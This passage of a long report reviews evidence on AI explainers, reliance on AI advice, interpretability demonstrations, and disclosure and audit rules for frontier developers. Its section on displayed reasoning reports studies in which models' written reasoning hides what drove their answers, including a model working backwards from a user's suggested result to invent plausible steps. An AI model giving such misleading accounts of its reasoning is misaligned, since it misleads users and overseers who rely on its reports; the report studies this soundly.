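Making people more suspicious of a system's advice reduces how often they accept wrong advice, but may increase how often they reject correct advice. The harm from this depends on how often the system is right. In the Estonian experiment, ChatGPT was right half the time because the researchers chose the puzzles to produce that rate. At that rate, students who read the full text made the wrong choice about ChatGPT's advice 43 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for the others.

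If the advice had instead been right 19 times out of 20 and the students had behaved the same way, those with the full text would have been wrong in about 37 percent of cases (0.05 × 48.7 + 0.95 × 36.8) and the others in about 21 percent. Students would probably adapt to a better model, so the real gap might be smaller. But chatbots have improved a great deal since the version of GPT-4o used in this experiment, and a lesson made up mainly of old mistakes could now do more harm than good.

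Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, found the same trade-off when they changed the AI's advice itself. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. Some advice came with a disclaimer, some had uncertain words highlighted, and some only hinted at the answer. With these changes, people followed bad advice less often, but they generally followed good advice less often too.

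Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. This is odd because ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes had no effect in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues or in a study of medical students that Blanchard and colleagues review. Perhaps the disclaimer helped Bo's participants because they had already committed to their own answer and could compare it with the model's when reminded to check.

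Stronger warnings don't seem to help. Peters and Scharlau urged people to be sceptical of an AI adviser whose advice got worse during an image-sorting task. This urging did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement from their research centre, TRR 318.

### Knowledge and enthusiasm

An explainer might also change whether people want to use AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, using data from several countries and six further studies, that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. The people they surveyed expected the reverse.

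Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A program that writes a poem appears to do something only a human could do, and the awe this inspires makes people keen to try it. The less knowledgeable did not think AI more capable or more ethical, so a higher opinion of the technology can't explain why they were keener to use it. The link between knowing less and being keener was also weaker for tasks that people don't regard as distinctively human, as the explanation predicts.

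This would suggest that an explainer can make people more careful, and that a company would gain little by using one as advertising. But most of the evidence compares people who already differ in knowledge, and they may differ in other ways too. Receptivity also means wanting to use AI, which is weak evidence of whether a user will accept a wrong answer.

Other surveys don't fit a simple rule that knowledge reduces enthusiasm. In April 2025 Pew reported that 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. Experts have chosen to work on AI and often profit from it, so they are a poor test of how a lesson would affect other people. In the Rutgers survey of 2026, daily users scored about the same on AI knowledge as everyone else, though Tully and colleagues' account suggests they would score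 lower. However, the scores were close to what guessing would produce, so a real difference may not have shown up.

### Overestimating one's understanding

People often feel that they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and found that the ratings fell after people tried to write out step by step how each one works. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, probably because people notice when they can't remember a capital.

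In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) found the same fall in confidence with AI. They showed people without technical training how much each factor had contributed to a model's individual predictions. Participants used these cases to form an idea of how the whole model behaved, but felt less sure of it once the researchers questioned them.

Diffusion Explainer could easily give visitors an illusion of understanding, because every box opens and every slider works. A small change to the page could correct this. Before showing the denoising loop, it could ask visitors to write two sentences on how noise becomes an image of a rabbit, then have them return to their answer at the end.

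*When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) reports a related effect of clear writing. Laypeople agreed more with the claims in genuine articles written for the public than in those written for experts, and were more confident in their own judgement of the claims. The researchers call this the easiness effect and argue that it leads people to underestimate how much they depend on experts. Agreeing with a popular article is reasonable if the article is right, but a user who found an explainer easy may also feel able to settle a question it never covered, such as whether a picture copied an artist's work.

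Knowing more about AI does not necessarily protect people from overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which ChatGPT users of every skill level overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more. They may have been confident that they could use the tool well, which is different from knowing whether a particular answer is right.

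The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27 percent of the questions correctly without the model and 9 percent with it. Motivation was also part of the problem, but paying people for correct answers raised accuracy with the model to only 16 percent, still below that of people without AI.

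### Explanations that come with an answer

Explainers describe a model in general, but many systems also explain individual outputs, for example with saliency maps, which people may misread even when the maps are accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed laypeople sentences with words shaded by importance and asked how important each word had been to the model. Word length and other irrelevant features affected their answers, even though the shading showed the importance directly. Replacing the shading with bar charts reduced some of the distortion.

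Professionals also make mistakes with such displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular interpretability tools on a dataset with deliberate flaws, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was sound. These were people who build models for a living, so members of the public probably won't do better after ten minutes with PatchLens.

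Written explanations carry a similar risk because they make an answer feel complete. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, adding an explanation to a chatbot's answer made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation only gives the reader more to agree with. But a source helps only people who open it, and few of the chatbot users CNTI interviewed opened the links every time.

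In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, a retrieved passage and an explanation by a language model. The explanations let people work quickly but made them less likely to notice errors, and there were early signs that this problem was worse for complex answers.

A bad explanation may also hurt people's judgment more than a good one helps it. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students' confidence did not predict which of their answers were right.

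### The reasoning that a chatbot displays

The explanation most people now see comes from the chatbot itself. Many products show the model's written reasoning, or a summary of it, above the reply. A reader who treats this text as a record of how the model reached its answer assumes that she understands it correctly and that it describes the real process.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people follow a model's written reasoning. They measured which earlier steps affected a later step, then asked readers to pick the influential one. Readers were right about 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Readers presumably looked for the step that logically led to the later one, as they would in a person's argument, but the model often depended on something else.

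A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic paper, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent. In the other cases, a user would have read a plausible argument with no sign that the hint had affected the answer.

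Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and mentioned that they had got 4 themselves. The model wrote down a cosine of 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4. The researchers found from its internal states that it had started from their answer and worked backwards to a cosine that would produce it. The written steps did not reveal this, though anyone with a calculator could have found that the cosine was wrong.

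Displayed reasoning can still be informative despite these results. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models harder clues that they could use only by working through several steps in writing. When models used these clues, their reasoning almost always mentioned them. The text is therefore most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. This provides less assurance for newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which can solve more problems without writing anything down.

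A user can still check the individual claims in the text. An explainer could also teach her to test the text's influence on the answer by letting her delete or change one step of an open model's reasoning and have the model continue from there. If she replaced the cosine of 0.8 with the correct value and the model still answered 4, she would have good reason to doubt that the written steps had produced the answer.

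## Explainers and interpretability demonstrations in public use

An explainer can only help people who open it and stay long enough to use it. In controlled experiments, researchers pay people to do both. Visitors to a web page or a museum can leave whenever they like, and researchers have studied their behavior much less.

### Visitor numbers

Transformer Explainer had more than 563,000 users by spring 2026, 150,000 of them in its first three months, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*. Lee and colleagues counted just over 10,300 users of Diffusion Explainer by 2024. More than a billion people use AI products, or about 1,800 for every Transformer Explainer user and 100,000 for every Diffusion Explainer user.

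These counts are rough. Websites usually count browsers rather than people, so someone who opens the page on a laptop and a phone counts twice, while a class watching a teacher's screen counts once. The counts also include anyone who left after ten seconds. Many users may also have some expertise. Cho and colleagues report that universities use Transformer Explainer in undergraduate and graduate machine learning courses, partly because a large class can run it without a server.

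Lack of demand may limit the numbers as much as lack of publicity. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, analysed 122,506 posts from 80 creative communities on Reddit between April 2022 and February 2025. Members mostly discussed how to get work done with AI tools, and much less how the tools work. Discussion of what AI can do and whether it is ethical surged only around major events, such as the release of a new model. People curious about diffusion may ask about it elsewhere, but a designer who wants artists to see an explainer should probably publish it when a new image generator is in the news.

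### What readers click

The best evidence on unpaid readers comes from interactive articles, which combine text with graphics that readers can manipulate. Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles*, recorded what readers did with three of them in more than 50,000 visits. One article was about dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes UMAP, which draws the trails of dots in Diffusion Explainer. The other two were about musical rhythm and tuning a guitar. Conlen (2021), in *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, gives these figures for readers on desktop computers:

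| Article | Median time on page | Reached the last section | Use of the interactive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical rhythm | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played a rhythm |
| Dimensionality reduction | 116 seconds | 76% | About 45% opened the details of an algorithm |
| Tuning a guitar | 78 seconds | 45% | 23% tuned all six strings |

Many readers use the controls, especially when the controls are central to the article. The median reader of the guitar article plucked its strings 22 times. But only 14 percent played its example of a more advanced tuning method, and 2 percent adjusted that example. At least half the readers of the article on dimensionality reduction never touched its slider. Many of the others pushed it to the opposite end, and only about 5 percent of readers went back and forth between moving the slider and looking at the items it rearranged.

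In Diffusion Explainer, the guidance slider is inside a panel that users have to open. If these users behave like Conlen's readers, many of them never find the slider, even though guidance is one of the topics on which people rated the tool furthest above a blog post.

Short visits are a bigger problem. When Cho and colleagues tested Transformer Explainer, they excluded anyone who spent five minutes or less on the material. At least half of the visits to the article on dimensionality reduction lasted five minutes or less, and only a quarter lasted longer than about six and a half minutes. The good quiz results for Transformer Explainer may therefore not apply to a typical visit. Still, if a quarter of its 563,000 users stayed longer than six and a half minutes, that would be about 140,000 people.

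Readers on phones left even sooner, after a median of 20 to 41 seconds, but many of the interactive features didn't work there. Conlen's articles spread through Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so other audiences may behave differently. The logs record clicks, which are only a rough guide to what people understood.

The claim, circulated among designers, that 85 percent of the *New York Times*' online readers ignore interactive graphics overstates what was measured. *In Defense of Interactive Graphics* (Aisch, 2017) traces the figure to Aisch's own measurement of how many readers clicked a prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015. The 85 percent had not clicked the button, but they could still have studied the graphic. Aisch mentioned the number in a conference talk, and others repeated it until it became the broader claim.

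The New York Times cut back on interactive graphics. The Mario Blog quotes the paper's graphics editor, Archie Tse, as saying, "Readers just want to scroll." Gregor Aisch agrees that designers should not hide essential content behind a click. A diffusion explainer could therefore show pictures at guidance scales of 1, 7 and 20 side by side as the visitor scrolls, and offer the slider to those who want to try other values.

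### Museums and schools

Museums can reach people who would never search for an explanation of AI. The touring exhibition *AI: More Than Human* had more than 50,000 visitors at the Frost Science museum in Miami by the end of June 2025, according to Loughborough University's AI Museum, an online catalogue. This is nearly five times the number who had used Diffusion Explainer by 2024. But the exhibition covers the history of AI and people's relationship with machines, so its visitors did not necessarily learn how a model makes a picture.

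Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions* (2025) describes *Adventures in AI*, an exhibit at the Exploratorium in San Francisco that tries to explain the technology more directly. Axios calls it a useful introduction to how AI works, suitable for children and adults. This is a journalist's opinion, not a measurement of what visitors learned.

Researchers have tried to measure this at smaller events. Kawabe, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Understanding from Interactive Machine Learning Experience*, studied visitors at a public event for a science museum. In interactive machine learning, people train a model by giving it examples and see how its behaviour changes. This is a good way to challenge the belief that programmers write all of a model's rules. It teaches people less about generative models, because the models in such activities usually sort things into categories.

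Zhang (2026), in *Designing for Public Enlightenment*, describes three exhibits about generative AI, each tested with about 20 people. In *Fool Your Friend*, at the Museum of Design Atlanta, visitors guess which of several social media posts AI wrote, then use AI to create a misleading post of their own. In *Chatbot of Truth*, tested in a laboratory, participants ask a robotic head as tall as a person a yes-or-no question, and a screen explains how far to trust a chatbot with that type of question. In *LuminAI*, at the Griffin Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago, visitors dance with an AI character.

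After using an exhibit, participants rated their current knowledge and what they thought they had known before. Ratings rose significantly for *Fool Your Friend* and *Chatbot of Truth*. Collecting both ratings afterwards helps because people who know little about a subject may not realise it until they have learned something. But it also lets visitors who enjoyed the exhibit report progress by rating their earlier knowledge low. In the experiments on Transformer Explainer and PatchLens, self-ratings sometimes did not match quiz results, so the exhibit ratings are weak evidence of learning.

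*Chatbot of Truth* teaches visitors which kinds of question are risky, an approach that worked in the trials on reliance. Its robotic head is a stranger choice because it could encourage visitors to think of a chatbot as a person.

Zhang also suggests an exhibit in which a container of water drains and an electricity meter runs when a visitor asks ChatGPT a question. This would show the water and electricity use that diagrams of a model don't show. The designers would have to choose the scale carefully, because a container that visibly drained after one question could lead people to greatly overestimate how much water the question used.

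An exhibition can also collect visitors' views. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence technology at a Korean science museum* (Cho, 2021) reports that more than a third of the visitors to a joint exhibition by Korea's national science centres wrote their views on sticky notes. Some were worried about the new technologies, and the organisers took the notes into account when they planned the next exhibition. This is closer to the dialogue that critics of the deficit model wanted than anything on Diffusion Explainer's page, although the notes don't show whether visitors understood what they had seen.

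Evidence from schools is even more limited. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions of AnimatedLLM with high-school students at a university open day and at Czech AI Days. They report generally positive feedback and say the tool gave them something concrete to discuss with the students. They give no test results, so teachers cannot tell whether a class would learn more from the animation than from a drawing on the board.

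### Learning by playing a language model

Games might keep people's attention longer than diagrams. Chen and Pu (2026) propose two in *Using Games to Learn How Large Language Models Work*, but have not yet reported testing them with players.

In *Learn Like an LLM*, players see 10 to 12 coloured shapes and get ten tries to guess sequences from a hidden set. Each shape stands for an English word, and the hidden sequences are sentences. Players get a point for every shape that can follow the one before it, and three more if the whole sequence is in the hidden set. They can pick up patterns without knowing what any shape means, and only learn at the end that they have been writing sentences.

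This is a clever way to show that a program can learn which words go together without anyone teaching it grammar. But the three-point bonus rewards players for finding exact sentences from the hidden set, while a useful language model has to write sentences that were not in its training data. Some players could conclude that a chatbot looks up stored text, which is already the most common misconception in the Searchlight survey.

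In the other game, *Tag-Team Text Generation*, the player and the computer write an answer together, one word at a time. The computer offers five words with their probabilities and the player picks one. Then the player proposes three words and the computer picks one at random. Players find that they can't carry out a plan for the sentence, and the game ends with an explanation that language models do not "think ahead" either.

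That lesson is wrong for at least one commercial model, which can prepare for later tokens even though it outputs one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, possible rhymes for the second line were often active in its internal states before it began that line. When they suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. Planning fails in the game because two players with different intentions take turns, whereas a language model uses the same network to calculate the probabilities at every step.

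Chen and Pu could keep the game and change the closing explanation. Players would still learn about probabilities and random choice, which the game represents well. Chen and Pu also worry that people might play without connecting the game to language models, so a test should check for both this and the mistaken lesson about planning.

### Demonstrations by laboratories and companies

Interpretability researchers have also shown their work directly to the public. For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let people chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers had found a feature in the model that became active when text mentioned the bridge, and they kept its activation high whatever the user typed. When someone asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

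The demonstration was funny and easy to grasp, but users had to take the explanation on trust. A hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge could have produced a similar conversation, and users couldn't rule that out from the chat alone. The evidence was in a technical paper. Users could have investigated the difference themselves if the demonstration had included a slider for the feature and a second chat with an ordinary hidden instruction for comparison.

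Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explained findings such as how the model plans rhymes in plain language. Readers could explore some of the graphs in the accompanying papers, but only for prompts the researchers had chosen. Anthropic later released software for tracing open models on other prompts. Cho and colleagues class the interactive articles and the tracing software as tools for experts, because using them often requires a deep background in machine learning.

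Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors type a sentence, see which features become active in an open model, and turn some features up or down. Other language models generated many of the feature labels, so a label such as "bridges" may not describe its feature accurately, and visitors should check it against the example texts on the site.

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released a tool for painting with the internal features of an image generator. A user picks a concept, such as a pyramid, and brushes it onto part of a canvas, and the model generates a picture with a pyramid there. Unlike Diffusion Explainer, the tool shows how a change inside the model can affect one region of the picture. But it uses SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few steps, so users don't see an image emerge gradually from noise.

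PatchLens, from 2026, is the most recent of these tools and the only one in the table whose makers tested users' understanding.

| Demonstration | What a visitor could do | Who chose the examples | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Chat with an altered model | Anthropic chose the feature, users wrote the prompts | No |
| *Tracing the thoughts* | Read about findings and explore some graphs | Anthropic | No |
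| Neuronpedia | Look up features and change some of them | Researchers chose the models, users can write prompts | No |
| Goodfire's painting tool | Place concepts on a canvas | Goodfire chose the concepts, users placed them | No |
| PatchLens | Read and replace internal states | Researchers offered examples, users could write their own | Yes, a quiz after use |

Companies choose striking examples for their demonstrations. People who have used Golden Gate Claude may assume that researchers can find and adjust any idea in a model, including a dangerous one. Anthropic reported getting satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, which would correct this impression, but that figure appeared in a long technical paper and not in the chat. A public demonstration could include a failed example next to a successful one, though this would make it less entertaining.

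### Who makes explainers

Making a good explainer takes a long time. Cho and colleagues spent over a year on Transformer Explainer, and the Exploratorium's exhibition took a year and a half to develop. The first version of Transformer Explainer showed only one block and one attention head, and instructors said that the idea of many blocks and heads remained abstract. The team then let users move between them. When some people still didn't know where to look first, the team added a 20-page guide inside the tool, which users later rated as its most helpful feature.

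The journal *Distill*, launched in 2017, was an attempt to create a permanent venue for this kind of work. Y Combinator's launch article, also titled "Distill", names Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain as the founding editors and expresses the hope that the journal's articles might become "a creative medium in their own right". Early articles explained attention, the mapping method t-SNE and a network that generates handwriting. *Distill* reviewed articles as other journals do, but also published the reviews of every article it accepted.

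In 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. Volunteers ran the journal, and the editors wrote that the extra work of running a journal had led to burnout. It no longer accepts submissions. Authors can still use its template and self-publish or submit to a workshop, but they have lost a journal where experts publicly reviewed interactive articles.

The field depends on a few people. Duen Horng (Polo) Chau of Georgia Tech co-authored GAN Lab, CNN Explainer, Diffusion Explainer, Transformer Explainer and Diffusion Explorer. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg worked on both TensorFlow Playground and GAN Lab. Shan Carter also worked on TensorFlow Playground and, with Chris Olah, on Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This overlap helps explain why so many explainers use the same expandable diagrams.

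The makers of explainers usually evaluate their own tools, so they have an interest in the result. They don't always get the result they hope for. For example, Lincroft and colleagues published an experiment in which users of their tool, PatchLens, scored lower than users of Transformer Explainer.

Companies that sell AI pay for some of this work. Transformer Explainer received grants from the American and Korean governments and gifts from companies including Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Amazon was also the local sponsor of the exhibition in Miami. These companies might prefer explainers that present a model as interesting mathematics over ones that cover whose work it was trained on.

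But funding alone doesn't explain why the diagrams leave out the source of the training data. AnimatedLLM, which had European and Czech public funding, focuses on much the same parts of a model. The designers' backgrounds and the format they inherited are more likely causes. A sponsor could still influence which projects go ahead, so museums and research groups should name their funders where visitors can see the names.

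### Explainers that chatbots build

Chat assistants can now build interactive pages on request, and Claude has been able to do this within a conversation since 2024. A teacher who can't program could ask for a page about the guidance scale, with her own examples and in her students' language, and have a first version in minutes. This removes much of the programming work that kept people from making explainers. They still need to find out where users get stuck, and much of the year spent on Transformer Explainer went into that.

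Errors may also be harder to notice. Suppose a student asks for an animation of how diffusion turns noise into a rabbit. The assistant could take a finished picture of a rabbit, cover it with noise and remove the noise as the student moves a slider. If it used the formula for adding noise in training, every frame would be a correct example of a noised image. But the rabbit would have been underneath from the start, so the animation would be a convincing demonstration of the mistaken belief that image generators retrieve existing pictures.

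She could expose the trick by changing the noise. The animation would show the same rabbit every time, while a real diffusion model would draw a different one. But someone who knows to try this already understands the main point of the lesson. The newest assistants may avoid this mistake, but a user who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to catch the ones they do make.

A public page has more people to check it than a page that a chatbot makes for one student. When Aisch's team at the *New York Times* published a graphic of European election results, readers used its pop-up labels to check parties and percentages, and found so many errors that the newspaper had to print a record number of corrections.

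It would be safer for an assistant to adapt a tool that experts have already checked. Transformer Explainer is open source, and volunteers have translated it and begun adapting it to other models. An assistant could also run AnimatedLLM's recording programs on a teacher's own prompts, so the new page would show a real model's probabilities instead of numbers the assistant made up.

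## What regulators, auditors and courts need to know

Anyone who doubts a number in Transformer Explainer can check it, because its code and model are public. Regulators, auditors and courts can rarely do this with a leading commercial model. They depend on what the company publishes, what the law requires it to hand over, and what it agrees to show outsiders.

### Disclosure duties in the EU and California

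The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into products. The duties began in August 2025 for new models, while developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

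The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to document the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used and the test results. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can request this documentation, but the public can't. Companies that build products on the model get a separate document about its abilities and limits. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

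If the documentation leaves a question open, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. An official who suspects that a developer has exaggerated its test results can use these powers to check.

The public gets only a summary of the training data. In the Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the large public datasets they used and state whether they also used licensed, user or synthetic data. For material scraped from the web, they must list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer). An illustrator could learn that a developer had scraped a big portfolio site where she shows her work, but not whether it had taken her pictures. If she publishes only on her own small site, it may well not be on the list. Under the Act's preamble, the AI Office is also not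 to assess the data work by work for copyright compliance. Artists could find out more about Stable Diffusion's training data in 2022, because the dataset was searchable.

The first Stable Diffusion may not fall under these rules. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts an image generator as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. CompVis reported using 150,000 hours on processors that can each do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. At full speed, that would be 1.7 × 10²³ calculations, but training seldom runs at even half speed, so the true figure is probably below the threshold.

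California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessment, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may black out trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

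Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk, but somebody first has to discover that a statement is false. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general may depend heavily on their reports.

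### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House has asked companies to hire auditors but has not made it a legal duty. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks this monitoring, and an independent auditor or evaluator judges whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

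Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but the law sets the accounting rules, and an auditor who signs off false accounts can lose the right to practise. The accord has no such rules, and its four layers include no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

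| Duty | What the company discloses | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Design, training, data, test results | The AI Office, on request | The AI Office and experts it appoints |
| EU training-data summary | Main sources and largest scraped domains | Everyone | The AI Office, but not work by work |
| California's published reports | Safety framework and risk assessments | Everyone, with redactions | The attorney general, without a required audit |
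| California's confidential reports | Safety incidents and risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services | State officials, who have no general right to test the model |
| White House Accord | Evidence about the company's controls | An auditor and a board committee | The auditor the company hired |

Government testing in the United States is also partly hidden. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Companies can also decline voluntary testing. In September, Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

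### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outsider invited in by a company can still learn a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, about half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

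METR's access included data on each stage of training, the computing power used for it, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR list that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls this kind of arrangement "employee-like access" and argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

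METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain.

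Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the headline figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly how much is missing.

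Public data are not enough to judge how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But that study was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, and evidence about how to train better models is much more valuable to a competitor.

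Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two, with a true figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

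An evaluator can also find that a company's conclusion lacks support without showing that it is false. METR (2026) did this in May with Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how people used a model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same heading. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that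 would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

An explainer could not have helped Byrne with this request, because he knew what he wanted to read and the company would not give it to him. Even the full report might not settle the matter for his committee, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR reports that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it.

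### How much access an audit needs

Companies' voluntary disclosures are a poor substitute for access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, such as the sources of their training data and the effects of their models on users. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers changed the questions and the set of companies, so the drop overstates any one company's decline in transparency.

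IBM scored 95 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, each scored 14. According to the index, IBM was the only developer that gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data and let auditors see it. The index gives points for disclosure, so a high score does not prove that the disclosed information is true.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal states, so she can trace a behaviour, alter the model or retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor with only a chat window can count how often a model refuses harmful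 requests, but she can't tell whether the developer trained it on the test questions.

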